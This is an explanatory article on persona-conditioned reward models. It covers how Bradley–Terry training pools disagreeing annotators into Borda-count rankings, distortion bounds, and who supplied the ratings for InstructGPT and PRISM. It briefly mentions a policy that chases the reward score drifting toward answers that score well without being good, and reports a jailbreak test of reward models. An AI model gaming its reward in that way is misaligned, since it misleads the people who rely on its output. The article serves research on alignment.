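# Persona-conditioned reward models and the question of whose preferences a learned reward encodes

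## How a reward model learns from choices, and what a persona adds

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. People choose between pairs of answers, developers fit the model to those choices, and the score then stands in for human judgement on unrated answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores shape how chat assistants write. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models as proxy objectives, meaning that the subsequent training optimizes the score rather than people's satisfaction directly.

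People often disagree about which answer is better. An aggregate reward model learns from the pooled choices of its annotators, with no information about who made each choice, so it gives each answer only one score even where annotators disagreed. A persona-conditioned reward model also takes a persona as input, which is any description of the person whose judgement it should predict, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. "Persona" here refers to the user, not the character that an assistant plays.

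### From choices to an assistant

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used pairs of short video clips instead of text. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

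In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to everyday requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs. Finally, they trained the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to get higher scores from the reward model.

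That last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Whatever the reward model has failed to learn about people's choices, the policy cannot learn from it either. For each answer the policy receives

reward(prompt, answer) − β × log( π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt) ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that chases the score too hard drifts towards answers that score well without being good. The method worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

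### Turning choices into scores

Choices are yes-or-no records and a score is a number, so something has to connect them. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is chosen, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and the ratings mean little apart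 from that.

Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the function that turns a gap into a probability. In words: take the probability that the model gave to the choice the person in fact made, and penalise the model by the negative logarithm of it. If the chosen answer leads by two points the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by two points the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes cost a great deal.

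The scorer is usually a language model with a single linear layer added. Lambert explains that this layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. An alternative is the LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to choose the better of two answers.

The usual test of either kind of reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the contractors who had supplied training data and 69.6% on those who had not. The small drop suggests that the model learned something the contractors shared, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts the choices of people unlike them.

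All of this assumes that one number per answer can represent what people want. *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's textbook, traces the assumption to von Neumann and Morgenstern's (1947) theorem that preferences obeying a few axioms behave like a single utility function. The lecture then argues that almost none of the axioms hold for annotators, whose preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions. The Bradley–Terry model can fit inconsistent choices because it predicts probabilities, but the aggregate version cannot represent two groups of people who are each fairly consistent and want opposite things.

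### A worked example: short or detailed

Suppose 100 people see the same question with a short answer and a detailed one. Fifty prefer short answers and fifty prefer detailed ones. In each group, 45 people pick the answthat suits their taste and five pick the other. Each answer therefore gets 50 votes, 45 from the people who prefer its style and five from the people who don't.

An aggregate model can adjust only the gap between the two scores here. Its average loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the gap is zero, because widening the gap in either direction raises the loss on one half of the votes more than it lowers it on the other. If the model is also given a persona that identifies the camp, it can fit a gap of 2.2 points in favour of the short answer for people who like brevity, and 2.2 points in favour of the detailed answer for people who like detail. The formula converts a gap of 2.2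 into a 90% probability, which matches how often each camp chose the answer it favours. The average loss falls to about 0.33.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) opens with this same conflict between concise and detailed answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) has a version with formal and casual answers. In both, the aggregate model scores the two answers almost equally and suits neither group.

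The gap would also have been zero if all 100 people had been indifferent and tossed coins, so the pooled scores alone cannot distinguish an evenly split population from an indifferent one. Researchers call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model does not receive. More votes from the same pool would not help, because they would only confirm the 50–50 split.

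Uneven splits behave differently. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that an aggregate model with no limits on its form reproduces the vote share for every pair it has trained on, so a 60–40 split yields a prediction of 60%. They describe this as majority voting. That seems slightly off as a description of the score, which still carries the minority's 40% in the form of a narrow gap of 0.4 points. It is a fair description of what happens once a system always picks the higher-scoring answer, because then the 60% get their way every time. (With more than two answers, and provided annotators compare every pair equally often, the pooled ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others, on average.)

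### Adding the persona

Adding a persona changes the score from r(prompt, answer) to r(prompt, answer, persona) and leaves the formula and the loss otherwise the same. This removes the assumption, which Li and colleagues call preference uniformity, that knowing who is choosing would not change the predicted choice. They grant that the assumption may be reasonable for factuality and safety, where the aim is to find what people have in common, but they think it is a poor one for matters such as style.

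A persona helps only to the extent that it predicts the choice. If the 100 people in the example had given their age, and a preference for brevity had been equally common at every age, each age group would have split 50–50 and the conditioned model would again have a gap of zero. So the form of the persona matters, as does what the user has to provide for it.

| Form of persona | What the reward model receives | What the user has to supply |
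|---|---|---|
| Stated style | An instruction or a setting, such as a request for short answers | A preference the user is aware of and can put into words |
| Written profile | A passage about the person's tastes, interests or background | The text, or past conversations from which a language model can write it |
| Demographic facts | Age, country, religion and the like | Facts that may be sensitive |
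| Past choices | Earlier preference pairs, placed beside the new prompt | A handful of recorded choices |
| Learned vector | A short list of numbers that stands for the person's preferences | A recognisable account, or a handful of recorded choices |

A stated style relies on users to say what they want. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) argue that this falls short because the average user struggles to write good prompts and many users could not name their own preferences if asked. Demographic facts are quick to give, but they describe a group and leave out how its members differ.

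Past choices avoid both difficulties but have others. Ryan and colleagues note that a system often has only 5 to 15 pairs from any one person. Each pair is also ambiguous, since someone who picked the shorter answer may have wanted brevity or may have spotted an error in the longer one, and the record doesn't show which. A learned vector compresses these records into numbers that neither the user nor the developer can interpret, whereas a written profile can still be corrected. Some recent designs combine forms. *EpiPersona* (2026) infers a persona from each past choice, then maps it to the nearest entry in a learned set of codes that all users share. *P-GenRM* (2026) replaces the fixed profile with a changing persona, which it infers together with the criteria for judging answers.

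Giving an ordinary reward model a persona can make it less accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took standard reward models, trained only on prompts and answers, and added up to ten relevant items from the user's history to the prompt. Accuracy fell below what the same models achieved with no profile. The models had not been trained to infer what a person wants now from that person's old questions. When the researchers trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of criteria for the current question, accuracy recovered and in many cases exceeded the no-profile level.

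### What a conditioned score is for

Developers can use a conditioned reward to train a policy, to pick the best of several finished answers, or to evaluate a system. These uses have different requirements for the score.

Best-of-N sampling is the least demanding way to use a reward model. The policy generates, say, 16 answers, the reward model scores each for the current user, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores for that user matters, and the policy doesn't need retraining.

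Training a policy for many users at once is harder because it mixes different people's scores. Poddar and colleagues point out that comparisons give information about the difference between two answers but not about the scale of the rewards, so the fitted scores may run from −1 to 1 for one user and from −20 to 20 for another. The second user would then dominate training for no good reason. To prevent this, Poddar and colleagues bound the scores, and they train a policy that takes the persona as an input too.

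When a reward model is used to evaluate how well an assistant suits a given person, the results are useful only if the model's judgments are correct. Ma and colleagues built a test of this from 2,830 questions. For each one, they had a language model write one answer that met the user's personal criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The best accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%, from Gemini-3-Flash as an LLM judge with no information about the user. Its success without that information suggests that personal criteria overlap with general quality, as the researchers acknowledge. Their human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general helpfulness, 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the others.

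The same researchers checked whether a reward model's accuracy on the test predicts how useful it is for best-of-16 selection and for policy training. They report a strong relation, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 across all the models. These are higher than the correlations for two older tests, but with six reward models compared, they could easily be due to chance.

### Three questions in one

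"Whose preferences does the reward encode?" can mean whose choices the developers collected, whose preferences the trained score matches, or whose preferences it ought to match. People easily confuse these questions, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Hiring records, surveys of annotators and rates of agreement between them help establish whose choices trained a reward model. For InstructGPT, the people who shaped those choices include about 40 contractors, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts they judged. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether annotators' responses express stable preferences at all. If many do not, a persona fitted to those responses will describe a mood or a guess. Conditioning on a persona also cannot make up for missing data, because if nobody from a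 group supplied choices, the model has nothing from which to learn that group's preferences.

A reward model's scores may not match the preferences of the people whose choices trained it. The model learns from a comparatively small set of pairs but can then score any answer, so *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) treats it as a separate annotator whose preferences researchers can compare with those of the humans. The evidence on whose preferences the scores match comes from mathematical results on the effects of pooling choices, experiments with simulated and real users, measurements of how minorities fare, and audits. In one audit, *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models towards a target group did not fix this. If personas work, their largest effect could be on whose preferences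 the scores match.

Whose preferences the score should match is an ethical question that measurements can inform but not settle. They can show who would be worse off under a given choice, and by how much, but even a reward model that predicted every person's preferences perfectly would leave open whose preferences should decide an answer that affects other people. Ouyang et al. said they were not claiming that their contractors, customers or colleagues were the right source of preferences. They suggested that future models might take the preferences of particular groups as an input, and recognized that developers would then have to decide which groups to condition on and how to let people opt out of processes that could harm them.

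## Mathematical results: what one reward does with disagreement

When half the annotators prefer a short answer and half a detailed one, an aggregate reward model scores the two equally. Its behaviour is harder to predict when the groups differ in size, when one group cares far more than the other, or when people compare more than two answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that, in general, Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count.

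### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues assign each person a utility for each answer, meaning a number for how much that answer is worth to that person. In their model people always choose the answer with the higher utility and toss a coin over ties, so any other split in the choices comes from hidden context. Write p(a, c) for the share of choices that go to answer a over answer c, and let an answer win half the time against itself. Then

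Borda(a) = the average of p(a, c) over all answers c.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs that all come up equally often, and a reward function that can give any answer any score. No real reward model meets these conditions exactly, because data are finite, some answers turn up more often than others, and a language model that scores one answer highly tends to score similar answers highly too. In the ideal case the theorem describes, any fault in the ranking comes from pooling, not from a shortage of data or a weak model.

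The proof looks at the point where the training loss is lowest. At that point a small change to any one score no longer helps, which gives a condition for each answer a:

sum over c of σ( r(a) − r(c) ) = sum over c of p(a, c).

The left side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for a, and the right side is the number of wins in the data. (The full version includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a solution and doesn't change the ranking result.) If we added an answer with score t, its predicted average win rate against the existing answers would increase with t. Each existing answer's Borda count is the value of this increasing function at its own score, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score.

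This condition fixes only the total number of wins for each answer. Predictions for single pairs can be wrong as long as the errors cancel, which can happen with only three answers. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 0.7. C averages 0.2. B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to both of its rivals. Solving the condition for this case puts B about 0.3 points above A and 1.5 points above C.

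| Pair | Actual share choosing the first answer | Share predicted from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores rank A and B in the wrong order, and more data would not help, because no three scores can reproduce all three shares. So with three or more answers, a single reward does not always follow the majority.

B is arguably the better compromise, since it is nobody's last choice while A is the last choice of 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could instead apply the Copeland rule to the same pairwise shares. That rule counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority, and it would pick A here. Choosing a voting rule is an ethical decision, and developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model have made it, often without meaning to.

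### The ranking depends on which answers people compare

B beats A only because C is among the answers compared. If annotators had never seen C, A would have won 60–40, and A would still win if C made up less than a fifth of the answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this problem also affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO has a built-in Borda ranking, which changes with the mix of answers that developers sample.

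In one example, two types of user are equally common. One type gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, at 5. DPO also ranks it highest when the third answer makes up 2% of the sample, but at 4% DPO ranks the first answer above the second, even though the users' preferences are the same.

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favour long summaries of a text, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it avoids heavy defeats. They call this the promotion of mediocrity. It is a drawback if each user could have had the length they wanted, but medium length might be a sensible choice for a single summary that everyone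 must share.

They also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the responses to estimate a reward for each option among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though each group ranked it only second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A modest change in the mix of sampled options changed the Borda winner. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because people were describing their own plans, and the researchers had to infer the rewards from how often each group gave each response.

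### When a minority cares more

The motivating example in *Distributional Preference Learning* is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the trained assistant mentions the grant less often. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

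Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the users might have high incomes, but they attach no utilities to the case. For illustration, suppose each high-income user values other content one point more than grant information, each low-income user values grant information ten points more, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. High-income users then choose other content 73.1% of the time and low-income users almost never do. Overall, other content gets

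0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 58.5% of the choices,

and the aggregate reward puts it ahead by log(0.585 / 0.415) ≈ 0.34 points. Average utility points the other way, with grant information ahead by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

Choices carry some information about how strongly people feel, but less as people approach certainty. If the low-income students preferred the grant information by a hundred points instead of ten, the vote share would move by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because someone who already picks grant information every time cannot express a stronger preference. Weaker preferences do affect the vote share, because people who hold them choose less consistently. If only 65% of users had high incomes, grant information would win with 52% of the choices even though most users mildly preferred something else.

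Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, calculate this discount for one tractable case. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. The aggregate reward then reflects a weighted average of people's tastes, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, P × (1 − P). That variance is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for a near-certain choice, so people with the firmest preferences get the least weight, and their weight approaches zero as their choices become certain.

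Regression on utilities would avoid the discount. If annotators could report their utilities as numbers, a model fitted by least squares would learn each answer's average utility, because the mean minimizes the average squared distance from a set of values. In the Pell Grant case, the model would rank grant information first.

Pairwise choices sometimes lead to the same ranking as regression. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary careless errors might meet these conditions, but disagreements over a topic that matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to another do not.

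Borda count and average utility can rank answers differently even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. In the paper's example, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest at 0, while 90% value B at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. B still has a higher Borda count than A (0.60 against 0.57), because 90% of people prefer B to C and only 60% prefer A to C.

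No method of analysis can always recover average utility from anonymous choices. Suppose everyone in two populations values one answer at 0. In the first population, half value a second answer at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. If people always choose the answer they value more, both populations split 50–50 and produce identical data. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to every continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry.

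Extra assumptions can get around this problem. Aouad and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model ranks the chosen option higher, and they prove that this ranks options correctly by average utility if tastes are spread symmetrically about the mean. They tested the method on simulated people calibrated to real ones, without requiring their tastes to be symmetric. Standard training disagreed with the population's average preferences 12% of the time, and the new loss reduced this to 8%. The method would fail in the Pell Grant case, where tastes are lopsided and 58.5% of choices favour the option with lower average utility.

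Whether average utility is the right target is also debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that gives stronger preferences more weight helps students who need financial aid, but it would also help fanatics.

### The incentive to misreport

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward insincere votes. In the three-answer example, A's supporters lose because B beats C so reliably. If they all pretend to prefer C to B, A's average win rate stays at 0.6, B's falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and C's rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so A wins. A also wins if only some of its supporters misreport, as long as more than a third do.

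Most annotators don't know enough to vote strategically. They would need to know roughly how others were choosing and which rival to vote down, but they see only a stream of separate pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from the voting rule and don't measure whether anyone acts on it. The risk seems greater for a chatbot that learns from public ratings, because a group could coordinate its votes. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of systems that learn rules for collective decisions, An and Du (2026) still list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

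Conditioning on a persona weakens the incentive to lie about preferences if a person's choices affect only the answers that person receives, because lying would make those answers worse. It weakens the incentive less when many people share one persona. If the system pools the choices of A's supporters with those of B's supporters, A's supporters could still gain by voting B down.

### One person's points and another's

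The Pell Grant arithmetic treated a point as worth the same to everyone, but people's choices cannot establish that it is. Only the gaps between a person's scores affect their choices, so the choices don't determine where that person's zero point lies or how well off they are in absolute terms.

Moving one person's zero point doesn't change how an average ranks answers, because it shifts every answer equally, but it does matter for any rule that depends on who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (up to a constant) ranks answers the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. This rules out maximizing the lowest group's reward, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do, unless something else fixes the zero points. Aouad and colleagues fix them by assuming that one option is worth exactly zero to everyone.

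The scale is the harder problem for averages. With an explicit noise setting, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(a over b) = σ( β × (u(a) − u(b)) ),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. Doubling a person's utilities and halving their β leaves every probability unchanged. Standard training gets a definite scale only by assuming the same β for everyone. Suppose two people value a detailed answer equally, but one reads carefully and picks it 95% of the time while the other is distracted and picks it 70% of the time. Their fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so the careful reader appears to care three and a half times as much.

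*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models differences between annotators by letting the noise level vary with their characteristics, while assuming they all share a single underlying reward. Inconsistent choices then count as lack of expertise, and choices that consistently go against the reward count as adversarial. This suits questions with correct answers, but on matters of taste it would treat a minority view as a mistake.

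*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead infers the strength of people's preferences from how long they take to decide. It uses a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Response times are easy to collect and don't require annotators to identify themselves. But they also depend on reading speed, answer length and interruptions, so a slow choice doesn't always mean a weak preference.

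Another option is to ask each person the same question repeatedly. With enough repeats, each person's utility gaps can be estimated from their choice probabilities. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats it takes to rank options by average utility, assuming that the repeats are independent and β is known. But people may remember their earlier answers, so the repeats may not be independent, and treating β as known assumes away the scale problem.

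### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest remedy, which is to find out where hidden context matters. In distributional preference learning the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version gives each answer a mean m and a standard deviation s, and sets

P(a over b) = Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ turns the standardised gap into a probability using the normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed scores.

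Estimating an answer's spread requires comparing it with several others, because the formula gives 50% for any pair with equal means, whatever their standard deviations. An answer that everyone finds middling usually beats bad answers and loses to good ones, whereas an answer that half the people love and half hate wins about half the time against both. In a small synthetic test that included divisive options, the method gave wide spreads to those options and no others.

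The researchers then tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The prompts alone revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the answers could explain. For the mean-and-deviation version, the share was 89% on the helpfulness labels, 77% on the harmlessness labels and 53% on the mixture, so the model detected the conflict without being told the criteria.

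The researchers also tested whether the spread could help against jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of 187 test pairs. The new model, using ten fixed scores and a cautious rule that judged each answer by the low end of its spread, did so in 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the cautious rule, the new model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, so the gain came from how the researchers used the spread. The experiment shows that the method can detect a strong conflict between two criteria, half of it created by relabelling, but not how well it detects subtler differences between people.

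A wide spread does not show who holds which view. In the Pell Grant case, it might flag grant information as divisive, but the spread would be the same for every student, and the cautious rule would tend to rank the information even lower. A spread also does not distinguish disagreement from carelessness, since both produce inconsistent choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice may make indifference look like a lasting difference between people.

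Collecting several preferences from each annotator can help separate these explanations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, while rankings of three or more answers can. A ranking records several of one person's preferences together. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second choice from the same annotator helps. They use pairs of choices to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then use that estimate to correct DPO's estimate of the average reward.

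### How much average utility pooling can lose

The Pell Grant example shows that pooled choices can pick the wrong answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much worse off people can be as a result. They define distortion as

(average utility of the best possible policy) / (average utility of the trained policy),

and take the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and data are unlimited. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost.

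When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. So in the worst case, people get less than half the highest possible average utility.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose β = 4.6 and 19% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 81% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. With these values, every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. The data look the same as they would if everyone were indifferent, so a method can only guess which answer is special, even though that answer has an average utility of about 0.19 and each of the others about 0.08.

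Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting scores. In the three-answer example, it picks A, which wins both of its contests. In the Pell Grant example, it still chooses the wrong content, because that content wins 58.5% of the choices.

Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. If the policy can move any distance from its starting point, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. If that distance is limited, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with one popular answer that annotators see constantly but the starting policy almost never writes. The fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with the popular answer but poor for the rare comparison between two others. Since the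 policy cannot move far enough to write the popular answer often, its choice depends on the poorly estimated comparison. If developers choose the comparison pairs in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit.

These worst cases were built to defeat the method, and they don't predict the loss for a typical assistant. Developers often collect comparisons between answers that the starting policy wrote, which rules out the mismatch in that construction. How badly RLHF can do in that setting is still an open question.

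### What a persona removes and what it leaves

Using income as the persona solves the Pell Grant problem. The reward model learns that high-income students prefer other content by one point and that the rest prefer grant information by ten points. Giving each group what it prefers yields 0.8 points more average utility than showing grant information to everyone, and two points more than showing it to no one. The exact size of the ten-point gap no longer matters much, since the system only has to rank answers for each student separately.

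A rough persona may not be enough. Suppose the system knows each student's school instead of their income, and 30% of the students at one school have low incomes. Other content still gets 51% of that school's choices, although students there would be 2.3 points better off on average with grant information. The Borda theorem applies within each persona as it does to the whole population, so its effect is harmless only when people who share a persona largely agree.

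Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a version of this for policies that take a user's group memberships as input. Groups may overlap, so one person can count as both a parent and a coffee expert. Their method learns from one comparison per user and matches Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once. A group's distortion approaches 1 if almost all its members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give. If preferences don't depend on group membership, the worst case is no better than with a single policy for everyone.

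The error for a group depends mainly on how many comparisons come from that group, so reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons in total. Adding more groups has a much smaller effect, since the number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned each person's ratings into a single choice for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The six overlapping groups included everyone together and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 with a coffee picked at random. Nash learning for the whole population therefore served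 the worst-off group less well than random choice. The researchers picked some groups because their tastes differed from the average, which probably makes the gain larger than it would be for arbitrary groups.

Shirali and colleagues give a mathematical reason to take personalisation to its limit and learn a separate reward for each person or type. They consider direct methods such as DPO in the case where every type of user has judged every pair. A direct method can find the policy with the highest average reward, but they prove that it must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Using all of the data requires a reward model for each type, which takes more training and storage.

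Even perfect predictions for each person would not solve the scale problem when people share an outcome. A school that can put only one item at the top of its website could know that 20 students prefer grant information, that 80 prefer other content, and how consistently each student would choose. To choose the item by average utility, it would still have to judge how ten points for one student compare with one point for another.

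## Records and surveys: who supplies the ratings and how far they disagree

The mathematical results assume that annotators are a fair sample of the people an assistant serves. In practice, developers and research teams use the annotators they manage to recruit, and may instruct them to rate by something other than their own preferences.

### The InstructGPT contractors

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) recruited roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and selected them with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. For flagging and ranking, the OpenAI researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements, so the test favoured people who already judged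 answers much as they did.

Nineteen contractors, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage points.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Neither figure directly measures how far people's tastes overlap, because the researchers asked contractors to work out what the user wanted. A contractor who disliked long answers but thought the user wanted one should have picked the long one. The instructions also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness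 first in the final evaluations. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, to save money, so most of the training data cannot show where contractors would have disagreed.

### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores large AI developers on openness each year, found that companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and what happens after release. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for naming its largest public data sources, with the entry "Not disclosed". That score covers datasets, not annotators, so it is only indirect evidence about who rates the answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on crowd workers, but it shares a single page with a section on training data and the start of one on usage policy, which leaves little room for demographic tables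 like those OpenAI published in 2022.

Public research datasets make it easier to trace choices to individuals. OpenAI's earlier data on summaries of Reddit posts identify each worker by number. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) found 40 workers who appear in both the training and test data and who averaged almost 2,000 training comparisons each. A worker number links one person's choices, which is enough to learn a user vector, but it doesn't describe the person.

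### PRISM: ratings linked to a description of the rater

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. In other countries they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each world region similar weight. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

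Participants first completed a survey that covered demographics and experience with language models, and asked them to describe their values and write instructions for an ideal assistant in their own words. They also rated the importance of various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with values averaged only 54, and its ratings varied widely.

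Each participant then held six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number to the participant. The top-rated model continued the conversation and offered two answers at each later turn. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words, so that length would not dominate the ratings. They collected 8,011 conversations.

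Afterwards, participants rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. Topic and task design may explain part of the mismatch, but a persona built from stated preferences alone may misrepresent what matters to people when they choose. The sliders also record how strongly people feel, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are hard to compare between people.

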